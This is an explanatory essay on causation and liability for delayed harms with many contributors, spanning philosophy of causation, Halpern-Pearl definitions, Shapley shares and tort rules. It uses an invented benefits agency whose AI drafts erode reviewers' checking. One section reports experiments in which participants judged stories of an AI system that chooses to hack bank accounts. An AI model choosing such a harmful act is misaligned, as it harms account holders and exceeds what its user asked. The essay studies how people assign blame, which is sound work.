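Economists have argued about whether real technologies behave like the urn. Their best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s, when typewriter makers were trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it, offices bought the machines that typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that this process locked in QWERTY long after its original purpose had disappeared, even though August Dvorak had patented a faster layout in 1936. He cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout quickly paid for itself.

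Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy tests were poorly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. They pointed to a later test for the US government, in which typists who switched to Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. They concluded that nobody had shown QWERTY to be the worse layout.

QWERTY's survival is good evidence that an early choice can shape what people do for well over a century. But a lasting choice is harmful only if people would have done better under another, and Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that part of David's case. Similarly, an agency might prove that it still uses an AI supplier only because it started with that supplier, but have no evidence that another would have served claimants better.

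The keyboard is also a single case, and people study it because it lasted, so it cannot show how often an early lead survives.

### Whether a cause of a cause is always a cause

If causation is transitive, every cause of a cause of an effect is also a cause of that effect, so the developer's decision is still a cause of the harm however long the chain becomes. The best-known defence of this view comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) says that one event influences another if changes in whether, when or how the first happened would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. He counts an event as a cause of an effect if a chain of influence connects them, even if the event itself does not influence the effect. The chains help him account for preemption, in which a backup would have produced the effect anyway.

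Lewis also appeals to what historians do. They trace a chain step by step and conclude that what came at the start caused what came at the end. If they didn't, he says, they could say little about causes, because over long periods nobody knows much about what would have happened otherwise. He is right that this is hard to know. Tracing a chain can show that an old decision was among the causes of a harm, but it can't supply an attributable fraction, because that depends on what would have happened without the decision.

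The usual counterexample to the transitivity of causation is a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, takes the example from a draft by Hall. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but hardly anyone would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Similarly, suppose the first version of the agency's system is so unreliable that the director appoints a second reader, who catches the extra errors. If causation is transitive, the supplier can claim that its faults helped to protect claimants.

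Lewis accepts conclusions like this. He describes such cases as a contest in which Black makes a move, Red counters it and Red wins, and he holds that Black's move helped cause Red's victory. He thinks people resist this partly because they confuse what usually leads to victory with what led to it this time, and partly because they expect a cause to make a difference to whether the effect happens. He grants that Black's move made no such difference. For an investigator, that matters more than whether the move counts as a cause, because the agency wants to know whether claimants are better off than they would have been with a reliable system, and they are not.

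Hitchcock rejects transitivity and offers a test in its place. The investigator maps the routes by which one event could affect another, picks one, and holds fixed anything that lies only on the other routes as it actually was. If changing the first event would then change the last, the route is active and the first event is a cause. The boulder fails this test because the hiker would survive without it, whether or not the hiker still ducked.

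The test also handles chains that break because each link depends on a different feature of the middle event. In Hitchcock's example, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist sets off a bomb with the left. The bite caused the left-handed push, and the push caused the explosion, but the bomb would have gone off without the bite. Now suppose a salesman's lunch persuades the agency's director to buy from supplier A instead of supplier B, and both sell equally overconfident systems. The lunch explains whose system the agency has, but not why reviewers miss errors. Laurie Paul, who defends transitivity, would say there was never a single chain, because the lunch caused one aspect of the purchase and a different aspect caused the errors. That is a good reply about the lunch, but it doesn't help with the boulder, where ducking links both steps.

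Hitchcock's answers depend on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model. He shows that the boulder's fall becomes a cause of the hiker's survival if the model includes the boulder's position a metre from the hiker's head and holds it fixed. If the boulder had been there without falling, the hiker would not have seen it coming and so would have died. Hitchcock leaves the position out because he finds that possibility too far-fetched, which is reasonable in this example. In a dispute about AI, each side will find different possibilities far-fetched, so investigators should agree on the model before anyone works out the answer. They can still sometimes trace causes through a chain of events, since Halpern has identified natural conditions under which causation in models of this kind is transitive.

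Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, adds that distance also seems to break transitivity. His writing of the paper depended on the Big Bang, but people don't usually call the Big Bang its cause. He proposes a further requirement that if the effect had not happened, the cause would not have happened either. Suppose the agency wrongly rejected one claimant's appeal. If the reviewer had caught the mistake, the most likely reason is that the reviewer was less tired that morning, and the developer would still have rewarded a confident tone. On this test, the reward did not cause that rejection. But if the share of errors caught across sixty offices had been 8 points higher for years, luck with individual reviewers could not explain the difference, and a different reward would be a plausible reason. An old decision can therefore count as a cause of the overall decline without counting as a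 cause of any particular mistake.

Broadbent calls the backward condition a crude way of expressing his idea, and the condition conflicts with Lewis's rules for counterfactuals. It also looks too strict for harms with many contributors. If the decline had never happened, some contributor would have been missing, but each could say that the missing one would have been another contributor.

### Stability and the right level of detail

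A causal chain from an old decision may be real and still depend on a long series of accidents. The philosopher James Woodward calls a causal relation stable to the degree that it would still hold if background conditions were different. He has used an example of Lewis's, in which a letter of recommendation gets someone a job in another city, where they marry and have children. The letter is among the causes of everything that later happens to those children, but almost any change along the way would have broken the connection. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) treats stability as a way in which true causal claims can differ. An unstable cause is therefore still a cause, though it is a poor guide to what will happen next time.

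Distance tends to reduce stability because every link depends on further conditions. If each of six links would hold in 90% of the plausible alternative backgrounds, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in only 53% of them (0.9⁶). This loss differs from the fading of the checking routine, which weakened predictably. The letter had an enormous effect in the one history where all the conditions were met.

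Some distant causes are reliably connected to their effects because something keeps restoring the connection. Suppose agencies compete for money by showing the ministry how cheaply they decide appeals, and nine in ten directors would buy an AI system under that pressure. One director's enthusiasm for AI then made a difference to the purchase only if their likely replacement would have refused to buy. The pressure is a more distant cause, but it would have led almost any director to buy the system.

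Woodward also thinks a good explanation should be proportional, meaning it has the right amount of detail. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile. "Because the tile was scarlet" is true, but it wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson tile. At the agency, "the developer rewarded a confident tone" has the right amount of detail. "The developer set the reward for confident wording at 0.3" is too narrow if any reward above 0.1 would have produced the same drafts. "The agency used AI" is too broad to explain the 8 points, because a system with plainer wording would have avoided them.

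Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's account can favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. For example, "Something made the reviewers less careful" would cover nearly every way the catch rate could fall, but would help nobody. Woodward has since reformulated proportionality to avoid such problems. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, reports that proportionality has been hard to define clearly and consistently, though advances in causal modelling now allow more precise definitions.

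The debate is unfinished, but investigators can already use part of it. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward describes proportionality as the extent to which a claim captures everything that a specified effect depends on. Investigators therefore can't settle the right level of detail until they have specified exactly which effect they are explaining. Specifying the effect first is useful for causes far back in time, which people tend to describe in words as broad as "automation" or "market forces".

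### Free choices that intervene

The developer could also argue that other people made free choices after it made its own. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that people ordinarily stop tracing a harm backwards when they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken. The smoker caused the forest to burn if an ordinary breeze spreads the fire, but if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

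For Hart and Honoré, a choice breaks the causal chain only if the person was free and informed. The director who bought the system may not have been informed if the developer had hidden a worrying test result. An office manager who halved review times because the budget left no alternative was hardly free. Reviewers who approved a draft too quickly didn't choose a four-year decline, and most of them could not have known that they were contributing to one. Slow-onset harms will often lack a free and informed choice, because few of the people involved can see how the harm adds up.

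The principle works better for responsibility than for causation. If the stranger had no matches, the forest would not have burned without the cigarette, and the same is true in the story with the breeze. Stability explains part of the difference. Wind is common, so dropping a cigarette in dry bracken would start a forest fire on many other days, while strangers with petrol are rare. But some free choices are as predictable as the wind. A developer that sells to agencies under pressure to save money can expect their managers to shorten reviews, and the managers' freedom doesn't make that outcome less likely. Courts' rules on when a cause is too remote also reflect what is fair to a defendant.

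### How people judge delayed causes

People tend to see a weaker causal link when an effect is delayed. In experiments that David Shanks and colleagues published in 1989, participants pressed a key and judged how strongly it caused a shape on a screen to light up. Their ratings fell as the delay grew, and with delays of more than about two seconds they could hardly tell a key that worked from one that did nothing. Later experiments by Marc Buehner and Jon May found that delay mattered much less when participants had a reason to expect it. Identifying what carried a cause's influence forward in time may therefore change what people believe, as well as what an investigator can prove.

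An event's position in a chain also affects how causal people judge it to be, though not always in the same direction. David Lagnado and Shelley Channon (2008) gave people stories in which several events led to a bad outcome. Participants rated later events as more causal than earlier ones, and deliberate actions as more causal than accidents or physical events. They also gave higher ratings to actions whose results were easy to foresee. But Amiram Vinokur and Icek Ajzen (1982) reported that people gave more weight to earlier events in a chain. Order probably matters less than what else people know about the events.

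These experiments used either delays of seconds or short written stories, so they are weak evidence about how a public inquiry would judge a decline over four years. They do suggest that an inquiry at the agency might blame reviewers too readily. A reviewer's approval is the last human act before a wrong decision, and it is deliberate, recent and easy to picture, while the developer's reward is none of these to an outsider.

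Formal definitions can favour late events too. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) builds on a definition in which the primary cause of an effect is the action that turned it from false to true, provided it then stayed true. This works well for a robot that becomes vulnerable on entering a risky location, but for a slow decline it could pick out a trivial event. For example, the agency might define failure as a catch rate below 70%, and the rate might drop permanently from 70.1% to 69.9% when one experienced reviewer retires. Under this definition, the retirement is the primary cause of the failure, even though it contributed only 0.2 percentage points to the decline.

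### Four explanations of the agency's decline

Broadbent gives an example of how an explanation depends on a contrast. If someone asks why he arrived late rather than on time, the presence of oxygen is a useless answer. He would not have arrived at all without oxygen, but it would also have been present if he had arrived on time. Oversleeping is a good answer because it distinguishes his late arrival from a punctual one.

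The agency's decline has four candidate explanations: the developer's reward for a confident tone, the purchase of the system, the cut in training, and the competition for savings. Suppose, as before, that the training cut lowered every office's catch rate by 4 points, and that the agency made the cut because it expected to automate. Each explanation best answers a different question about the end of year 4.

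| Question (invented case) | Best answer | Points explained |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the early adopters catch 60% of planted errors rather than the 75% caught elsewhere? | The purchase, which put the system in those offices first | 15 |
| Why did they catch 60% rather than 68%? | The developer's reward for a confident tone | 8 |
| Why did the offices without AI catch 75% rather than 79%? | The training cut | 4 |
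| Why did the early adopters catch 60% rather than the 79% they would have caught if the agency had never planned to automate? | The competition for savings | 19 |

In the first question, the training cut is like oxygen in a fire. It hurt the early adopters and the other offices equally, so it can't explain the gap between them. The points for each cause don't add up to the 20 that the early adopters lost, because the causes overlap. The reward's 8 points are part of the purchase's 15, and the competition accounts for both the purchase and the training cut.

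With these invented numbers, the cause furthest back explains the most. This assumes that the agency would have kept its old arrangements without competition for savings. If there was a 40% chance that it would have automated and cut training anyway, perhaps to clear its backlog, the competition accounts for about 11 points on average. The estimate for the reward is much more certain, because the agency can test confident drafts against plain ones.

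The four explanations also differ in how the original cause still has an effect. The reward persists through the model's weights, the purchase through a contract, and the training cut through the reviewers who joined after it. The ministry renews the competition with every budget, so it is a present cause as well as an old one, which makes it more stable than the others. With a different director or developer, the agency would probably still have automated.

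Which comparison to use depends on who is making a decision. A regulator considering a rule on how confidently AI systems may write needs to compare 60% with 68%. A new director deciding whether to retrain the reviewers needs to compare 75% with 79%. A minister who blames the supplier and cancels the contract has acted on the first comparison. But if the ministry still rewards the cheapest appeals, the agency will probably buy another system and have no more money for training than before.

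## Dividing a harm among many contributors

The points in the four explanations of the invented agency's decline add up to more than the early adopters lost. That is fine when each figure is the answer to a different question, but if a court makes the people responsible pay, their shares must not add up to more than the harm. The usual test of a contribution is whether the harm would have happened without it, and this test fails when contributors are numerous or easy to replace.

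### When the harm would have happened anyway

Under the legal but-for test, someone's choice caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose an agency wrongly rejected an appeal because a reviewer overlooked a mistake in a draft. The developer had chosen a confident tone for drafts, and the office manager had shortened the review. Either choice alone would have been enough to hide the mistake, so under the test neither person caused the rejection. Yet the reviewer would have caught the mistake if both had chosen differently. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the effect.

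In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. A developer relies on this when it argues that another developer would have released the same thing. To support that argument, it has to show how likely the same harm was without its product and when that harm would have begun. Suppose supplier A sold the agency its system while supplier B was offering an equally overconfident one. If the agency would certainly have bought from B at once, A's refusal to sell would have avoided none of the 8 points that the confident tone accounts for. If there was a one-in-four chance that the agency would have bought a plainer system instead, refusal would have avoided 2 points on average. If B's system was still a year from completion, A's sale caused whatever extra errors reviewers missed in that year.

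It also covers only the decision to sell. A could have sold a system with plainer wording, which would have saved all 8 points if the agency still bought it, whatever B offered.

The but-for test fails again when a result needs more contributions than any one person makes. Suppose the developer corrects the system each time reviewers have filed 50 error reports, and each correction spares 50 claimants a wrong rejection. If a reviewer is too busy to file one report, the missing report will almost always make no difference. But if every reviewer decides not to file for that reason, the developer never corrects the system.

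### Contributions too small to notice

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case in 1984. A thousand torturers each used to have their own victim, and each caused severe pain by turning the dial on that victim's machine a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the dial on each of the thousand machines once. Every victim suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

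Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He rejected the principle, quoted in Shrader-Frechette (1987), that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects if those effects are imperceptible. One argument against it is that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. His other explanation, quoted in the New Statesman, is that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". On this view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This identifies who took part, but it doesn't show how to divide the harm among them.

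In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to explain such cases by the effects of single acts. He begins with a factory owner who poisons a stream and kills a girl in the next village, a case that the but-for test handles easily. For cases with a threshold, he turns to expected effects. *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), a summary of his argument, uses the example of buying a chicken. If only one purchase in N makes a difference, but that purchase causes N more deaths, each purchase causes 1/N × N = 1 death on average. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who skips an error report has a 1-in-50 chance of denying 50 claimants a correction, so each skipped report leaves one wrong rejection uncorrected on average.

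This works only when people know too little about their position to make a better estimate than the average. If the developer resets the count every quarter and reviewers never file more than 20 reports in a quarter, one more report has no chance of triggering a correction.

Kagan also argues that the torturers face a hidden threshold. The victim reports no pain at the start and severe pain at the end, so the report must change at some turn of the dial. Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that a change in the report does not prove that the victim feels any different. Severe pain might build up even if no single turn makes the victim feel worse, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Looking for the difference each act makes would then miss the harm, a difficulty Nefsky calls the Problem of Collective Harm.

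Her objection is convincing for vague harms, and a population's loss of influence may be one of them. It is weaker when the harm is a frequency. Suppose the agency shortens its reviews from twenty minutes to ten in 60 cuts of ten seconds each, and the catch rate falls by 12 points. No reviewer would notice a ten-second cut, but each one lowers the catch rate by 0.2 points on average, so reviewers miss 20 more errors in every 10,000 faulty drafts. Shrader-Frechette similarly argues that probabilistic risk assessment deals better than Parfit's account with allegedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people. The agency still can't measure the effect of one cut directly, because it would need roughly 800,000 planted errors in each group to detect a 0.2-point difference, so it has to measure the total drop and divide it by the number of cuts.

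McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers a version of Parfit's case in which each torturer inflicts a small but perceptible harm on many victims, so no torturer can claim to have harmed nobody. An official who makes a thousand claimants each wait one more day is in the same position.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but allow investigators to apply it in altered circumstances. They describe a situation with a model M, made up of variables and of equations that show how each variable depends on the others, and a context u, which fixes the background. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the original definition from 2001. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

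1. The event and the outcome both happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
2. The variables divide into two groups, W and Z, with X in Z. For some values x′ and w′,
   - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ
   - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets condition 2.

The symbol ⊨ means "it is true in this model that", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and [X ← x′] means that someone sets X to x′ from outside. Condition 2(a) is the but-for test under changed circumstances. With W set to w′, the outcome disappears when X changes. Condition 2(b) checks that the change in W does not remove the outcome by itself. With W changed but X as it was, the outcome must still occur, even if some of the variables in Z go back to their actual values.

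In the overdetermined rejection, the investigator imagines that the review had been full length. Whether the reviewer misses the mistake then depends on the confident tone, so the tone is a cause. By the same reasoning, the short review is also a cause.

In the standard example of preemption, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock never hit it, so condition 2(b) rules out his throw. An investigator can model the two suppliers the same way, using variables for whose system the agency installed. A's sale is then a cause of the missed errors, but B's offer is not. This answers the claim that A caused nothing because B was ready to step in, but it doesn't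 change how much harm A would have prevented by refusing.

The original definition also gives results that few people would accept. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. The definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death. Halpern and Pearl tightened condition 2(b) in 2005 to deal with this, but other counterexamples followed. In a 17–2 election, adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes the two people who voted for the loser causes of the winner's victory.

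Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaces condition 2 with a simpler one. An investigator may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values w:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

This avoids both results. It also changes the verdict on the rejected appeal, because the investigator can no longer imagine a longer review. The tone and the short review are now each part of a single cause. Halpern does not claim to have proved any version right and says the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

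### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

An actual cause either exists or it doesn't, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this contributor. A party that is not a cause has a degree of zero.

Their main example is a vote among 11 people. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

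These degrees are not shares. They add up to 6 in the close vote and to 11/6 in the unanimous one. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does divide a total. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the joint behaviour of several AI agents, gives the formula for contributor i among N contributors:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ Y(S ∪ {i}) − Y(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and Y is the outcome when only that group contributes. If the contributors join one at a time in random order, each one's share is the average change in the outcome when they join. The shares add up to the total effect, and contributors who play identical roles get equal shares.

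If the winner's supporters join one at a time in random order, while everyone else votes against, the sixth supporter always decides the result. Each of the six supporters in the close vote has a 1-in-6 chance of being sixth, and each of the 11 in the unanimous vote has a 1-in-11 chance.

| Vote | Could one supporter have reversed it? | Degree of responsibility | Sum of degrees | Shapley share | Sum of shares |
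|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | Yes | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 11 to 0 | No | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility shows how close a contributor came to being decisive, which helps identify who could have prevented a harm, but it would be a mistake to use it to divide a bill. It can also ignore the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls a single vote. If the large voter can split their votes evenly, the small voter has a degree of 1/2, since one vote would then decide the result. If each voter must cast all their votes as a block, the Shapley shares are 1 for the large voter and 0 for the small one.

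Shapley shares are most useful when causes interact. Suppose that with plain drafts and full-length reviews, the agency's system would have done no damage and reviewers would have caught 75% of planted errors at the end of year 4. They would have caught 72% with confident drafts alone and 68% with short reviews alone. With both, they caught 60%.

| Method (invented numbers) | Confident tone | Short reviews | Total |
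|---|---|---|---|
| Add each cause on its own | 3 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| Remove each cause on its own | 8 points | 12 points | 20 points |
| Shapley share | 5.5 points | 9.5 points | 15 points |

Only the Shapley shares add up to the 15 points that the reviewers lost. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same problem in tracing AI agents' failures. When a failure requires two bad steps, testing each step while the other stays bad makes both look fully responsible, and testing each while the other is rerun makes both look irrelevant. The Shapley value assigns each step half the responsibility.

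The method needs an outcome for every combination of contributors, including many that never occurred. Sixty offices have more than a billion billion combinations, so analysts have to sample them. The shares also depend on how the investigator counts contributors. If three companies were each necessary for a harm, each gets a third. If one of them splits its work between two subsidiaries and both are necessary, each of the four companies gets a quarter, and the divided firm's total share rises to a half. Investigators should settle the list of contributors before they calculate anything. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide financial losses among faulty messages, cites work arguing that a failure with several agents often has more than one plausible attribution.

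Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure of fault, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern also note that a court may consider what a person should have known rather than what they did know. Under that standard, a developer could not escape blame by avoiding tests of its system's tone.

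### Decisions that respond to one another

People who contribute to a slow harm usually see what others have done and adapt to it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies sequences of decisions by several agents who each have only partial information. It gives two counterexamples to existing definitions of actual causality.

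In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is not yet poisoned. He poisons it the first time, and the victim dies. To imagine the victim surviving, an investigator has to change both decisions, so the but-for test makes the assassin's decision not to add poison the second time part of the cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that he made that decision only because the water was already poisoned. They propose that a decision can be part of a cause only if the person would have had the same information in the imagined alternative.

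In the other, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. He chooses the water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Halpern's modified definition lets the investigator hold the poisoned wine fixed and imagine the antidote in the wine instead of the water. The victim would then have lived, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. An auditor at the agency could be in the same position if managers watch which appeals she checks and shorten the reviews of the others.

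Their own definition starts from the smallest set of decisions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. A decision in this set is part of the cause if the person would have faced it with the same information, and only a background condition if the information would have been different. On this definition, the first poisoning and the poisoned wine are causes, and the bodyguard's choice is not.

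Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how they measure the degree of responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the assassin has a degree of 1 without a backup plan but 1/2 with one, so planning to try again halves his responsibility. The new measure gives 1 in both cases. It would also stop a developer from reducing its responsibility by pointing out that it would have released a similar system a year later.

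They tested the definitions on a simulated card game between two teams of two. In most of the games examined where the two agents under study made 12 decisions between them, Halpern's definition wrongly treated at least two of those decisions as parts of causes. Correcting the errors changed the agents' combined degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the method. These calculations assume that the investigator knows exactly how every agent would have reacted to every situation. An investigator can know this in a simulated card game, but at the agency would have to infer it from emails and past behaviour.

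A rule for dividing responsibility can change behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. Under the paper's Shapley-based method, an agent cannot reduce its share of responsibility by gaining more influence.

### How people assign causality to AI, users and developers

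Juries and the public judge who caused a harm without calculating Shapley values. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. They read about an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated how far each party had caused the loss on a scale from 0 to 100.

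| Story | AI system | Human user |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack accounts | 62 | 82 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |

Participants gave the higher rating to whoever had chosen the harmful act, even when the AI carried it out. But they treated humans and AI differently. When the AI asked a human to make money and the human chose hacking, the human's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30.

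Another experiment added the developer, who had either ignored a worrying test result or failed to run the test. Participants rated the developer's causal role about equally in both versions. When the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the developer as at least as causal as the AI, although the developer's decision was much further from the harm. Adding the developer lowered the user's rating and left the AI's almost unchanged.

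The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user only asked for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and participants had not been told to divide a fixed total.

These ratings of short stories about a sudden crime are some evidence of how a jury might react, but they cannot replace measuring how much each party contributed. If a lawyer describes the agency's system as a model and a separate drafting tool, jurors may see the director who bought it as less of a cause, but the description doesn't change how many errors reviewers missed.

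### Legal rules for sharing liability

Courts have handled cases about harms with many contributors for decades. Their rules differ most in what happens when one contributor has gone bankrupt or can't be found. The table does not cover standards of proof or time limits.

| Rule | What the claimant must show | What each contributor pays | If one has vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Each contributed to a harm that nobody can divide | Up to the whole, with a right to recover from the others | The others cover its share |
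| Market share (*Sindell*) | The defendants sold the same product and made up a substantial share of the market | Its share of the market | The claimant loses that share |
| Increased risk (*Fairchild*) | Each wrongly added to the risk, and science cannot identify whose exposure caused the disease | Up to the whole | The others cover its share |
| Increased risk (*Barker*) | The same as in *Fairchild* | Its share of the total risk | The claimant loses that share |
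| Superfund | Each has a legally defined link to a polluted site | Up to the whole, unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm | The others or the government cover its share |
| US vaccine fund | A listed injury within a set time after vaccination, or proof that the vaccine caused it | A tax on each dose | The fund still pays |

Suppose three suppliers contributed 50%, 30% and 20% of a claimant's loss of $100,000, and the 30% supplier is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full sum from either of the others. If those two then split it in proportion to their contributions, they pay about $71,400 and $28,600. Under a proportional rule, they pay $50,000 and $20,000, and the claimant does not recover the remaining $30,000. The choice of rule matters more when a harm takes longer to appear, because more of the contributors will be gone by then.

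*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned a harm that took many years to appear. Pregnant women had taken the drug DES, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters could rarely find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The Supreme Court of California let them recover from each maker according to its market share, unless the maker could prove it had not supplied the pills. In 1988 the court confirmed that no maker had to cover another's share.

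Market share was a reasonable substitute for causal share because the pills were alike. AI systems differ, as the two chatbots in the Turkish school trial did, so the market-share rule would charge a careful supplier as much per customer as a careless one. An agency's records will also usually show whose system it used.

In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust at several employers and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that appears decades later. Nobody could tell which employer's dust had caused it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that every employer that had materially increased the risk was fully liable. Four years later, in *Barker*, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma, partly because so many employers and insurers had disappeared. Dividing liability by share of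 risk would suit AI harms only if investigators knew how risk grows with exposure.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes dividing liability for AI by tracing the human decisions behind a system, from choosing its objective to training, deploying, using and supervising it. Each party's share would depend on how specific its intentions were, what it could foresee and what its decisions caused. This gives a court a useful list of people to examine, but it doesn't provide a way to convert a vague intention into a percentage of liability.

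Where shares are hard to prove, Hilbert suggests Superfund, the US law on cleaning up toxic sites, as one model. He describes each party as liable for its share, but courts can make one party pay for everything unless it proves that the harm is divisible. A rough estimate can be enough proof, as in a 2009 case where the US Supreme Court accepted a lower court's calculation of what a group of railways owed. The lower court had multiplied the railways' 19% of the land by 45% of the time and two-thirds of the pollution to get about 6%, then raised this by half, to 9%, to allow for error. An AI supplier with records of where and how long people used its system could make a similar argument.

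The vaccine fund avoids dividing the harm among contributors. According to Hilbert, about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers similar pooled schemes for AI but questions whether public money should cover private risks when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Tran adds that insurance markets already struggle with complex harms that spread slowly.

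Taxing AI suppliers would address the objection about public money, but a flat tax would give them no reason to make their systems safer. The fund could charge less to suppliers whose customers' reviewers keep catching planted errors, though it would then need the same measurements as a court.

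## Proving a delayed harm in court

A person who sues over a delayed harm has to show that courts compensate that kind of damage, that the product can cause it, that it did so in her case and, in a negligence case, that the defendant should have foreseen it. She also has to sue before the deadline.

Suppose that at the end of year 6, a reviewer at one of the invented agency's early-adopting offices misses a mistake in a draft and wrongly rejects a woman's appeal. She goes without income for months, then sues the supplier of the AI system.

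### Damage that courts compensate

The claimant's most obvious loss is money, but American courts generally don't make manufacturers pay strangers for purely financial losses, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive excludes them too. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so she would be in a better position if a doctor had diagnosed her with depression after the months without income. She would then also have to prove that the loss of income caused the depression.

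A reviewer whose skills have faded has an even weaker claim. A court is unlikely to treat the loss as damage unless he loses his job or part of his pay because of it. Many slow-onset harms start this way, and a court can compensate them only when somebody falls ill, years after the cause.

### What experts may infer about general causation

In *Social Media Cases* (2025), the Los Angeles Superior Court decided which experts could testify in a large group of lawsuits that young people and their parents brought against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Judge Carolyn Kuhl explained that an expert who testifies that a product can cause a type of harm doesn't have to rule out other causes or know anything about the individual claimant.

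California judges check whether an expert's reasoning is sound and leave the jury to choose between experts. Kuhl relied on two earlier appeals with different outcomes. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), the trial judge had excluded an expert because no study linked diesel exhaust to the particular cancer that killed a railway worker. The appeal court reversed that ruling because experts may combine several kinds of evidence, and the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose because the research is unfinished. In the *Onglyza* cases (2023), an expert blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on one trial, whose researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive. The court excluded the expert because he admitted the finding could be due to chance and ignored other human studies that found no link.

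An expert who told a court that AI erodes doctors' skills, citing only the Polish colonoscopy study and ignoring the larger Norwegian one, would be in much the same position as the expert in *Onglyza*.

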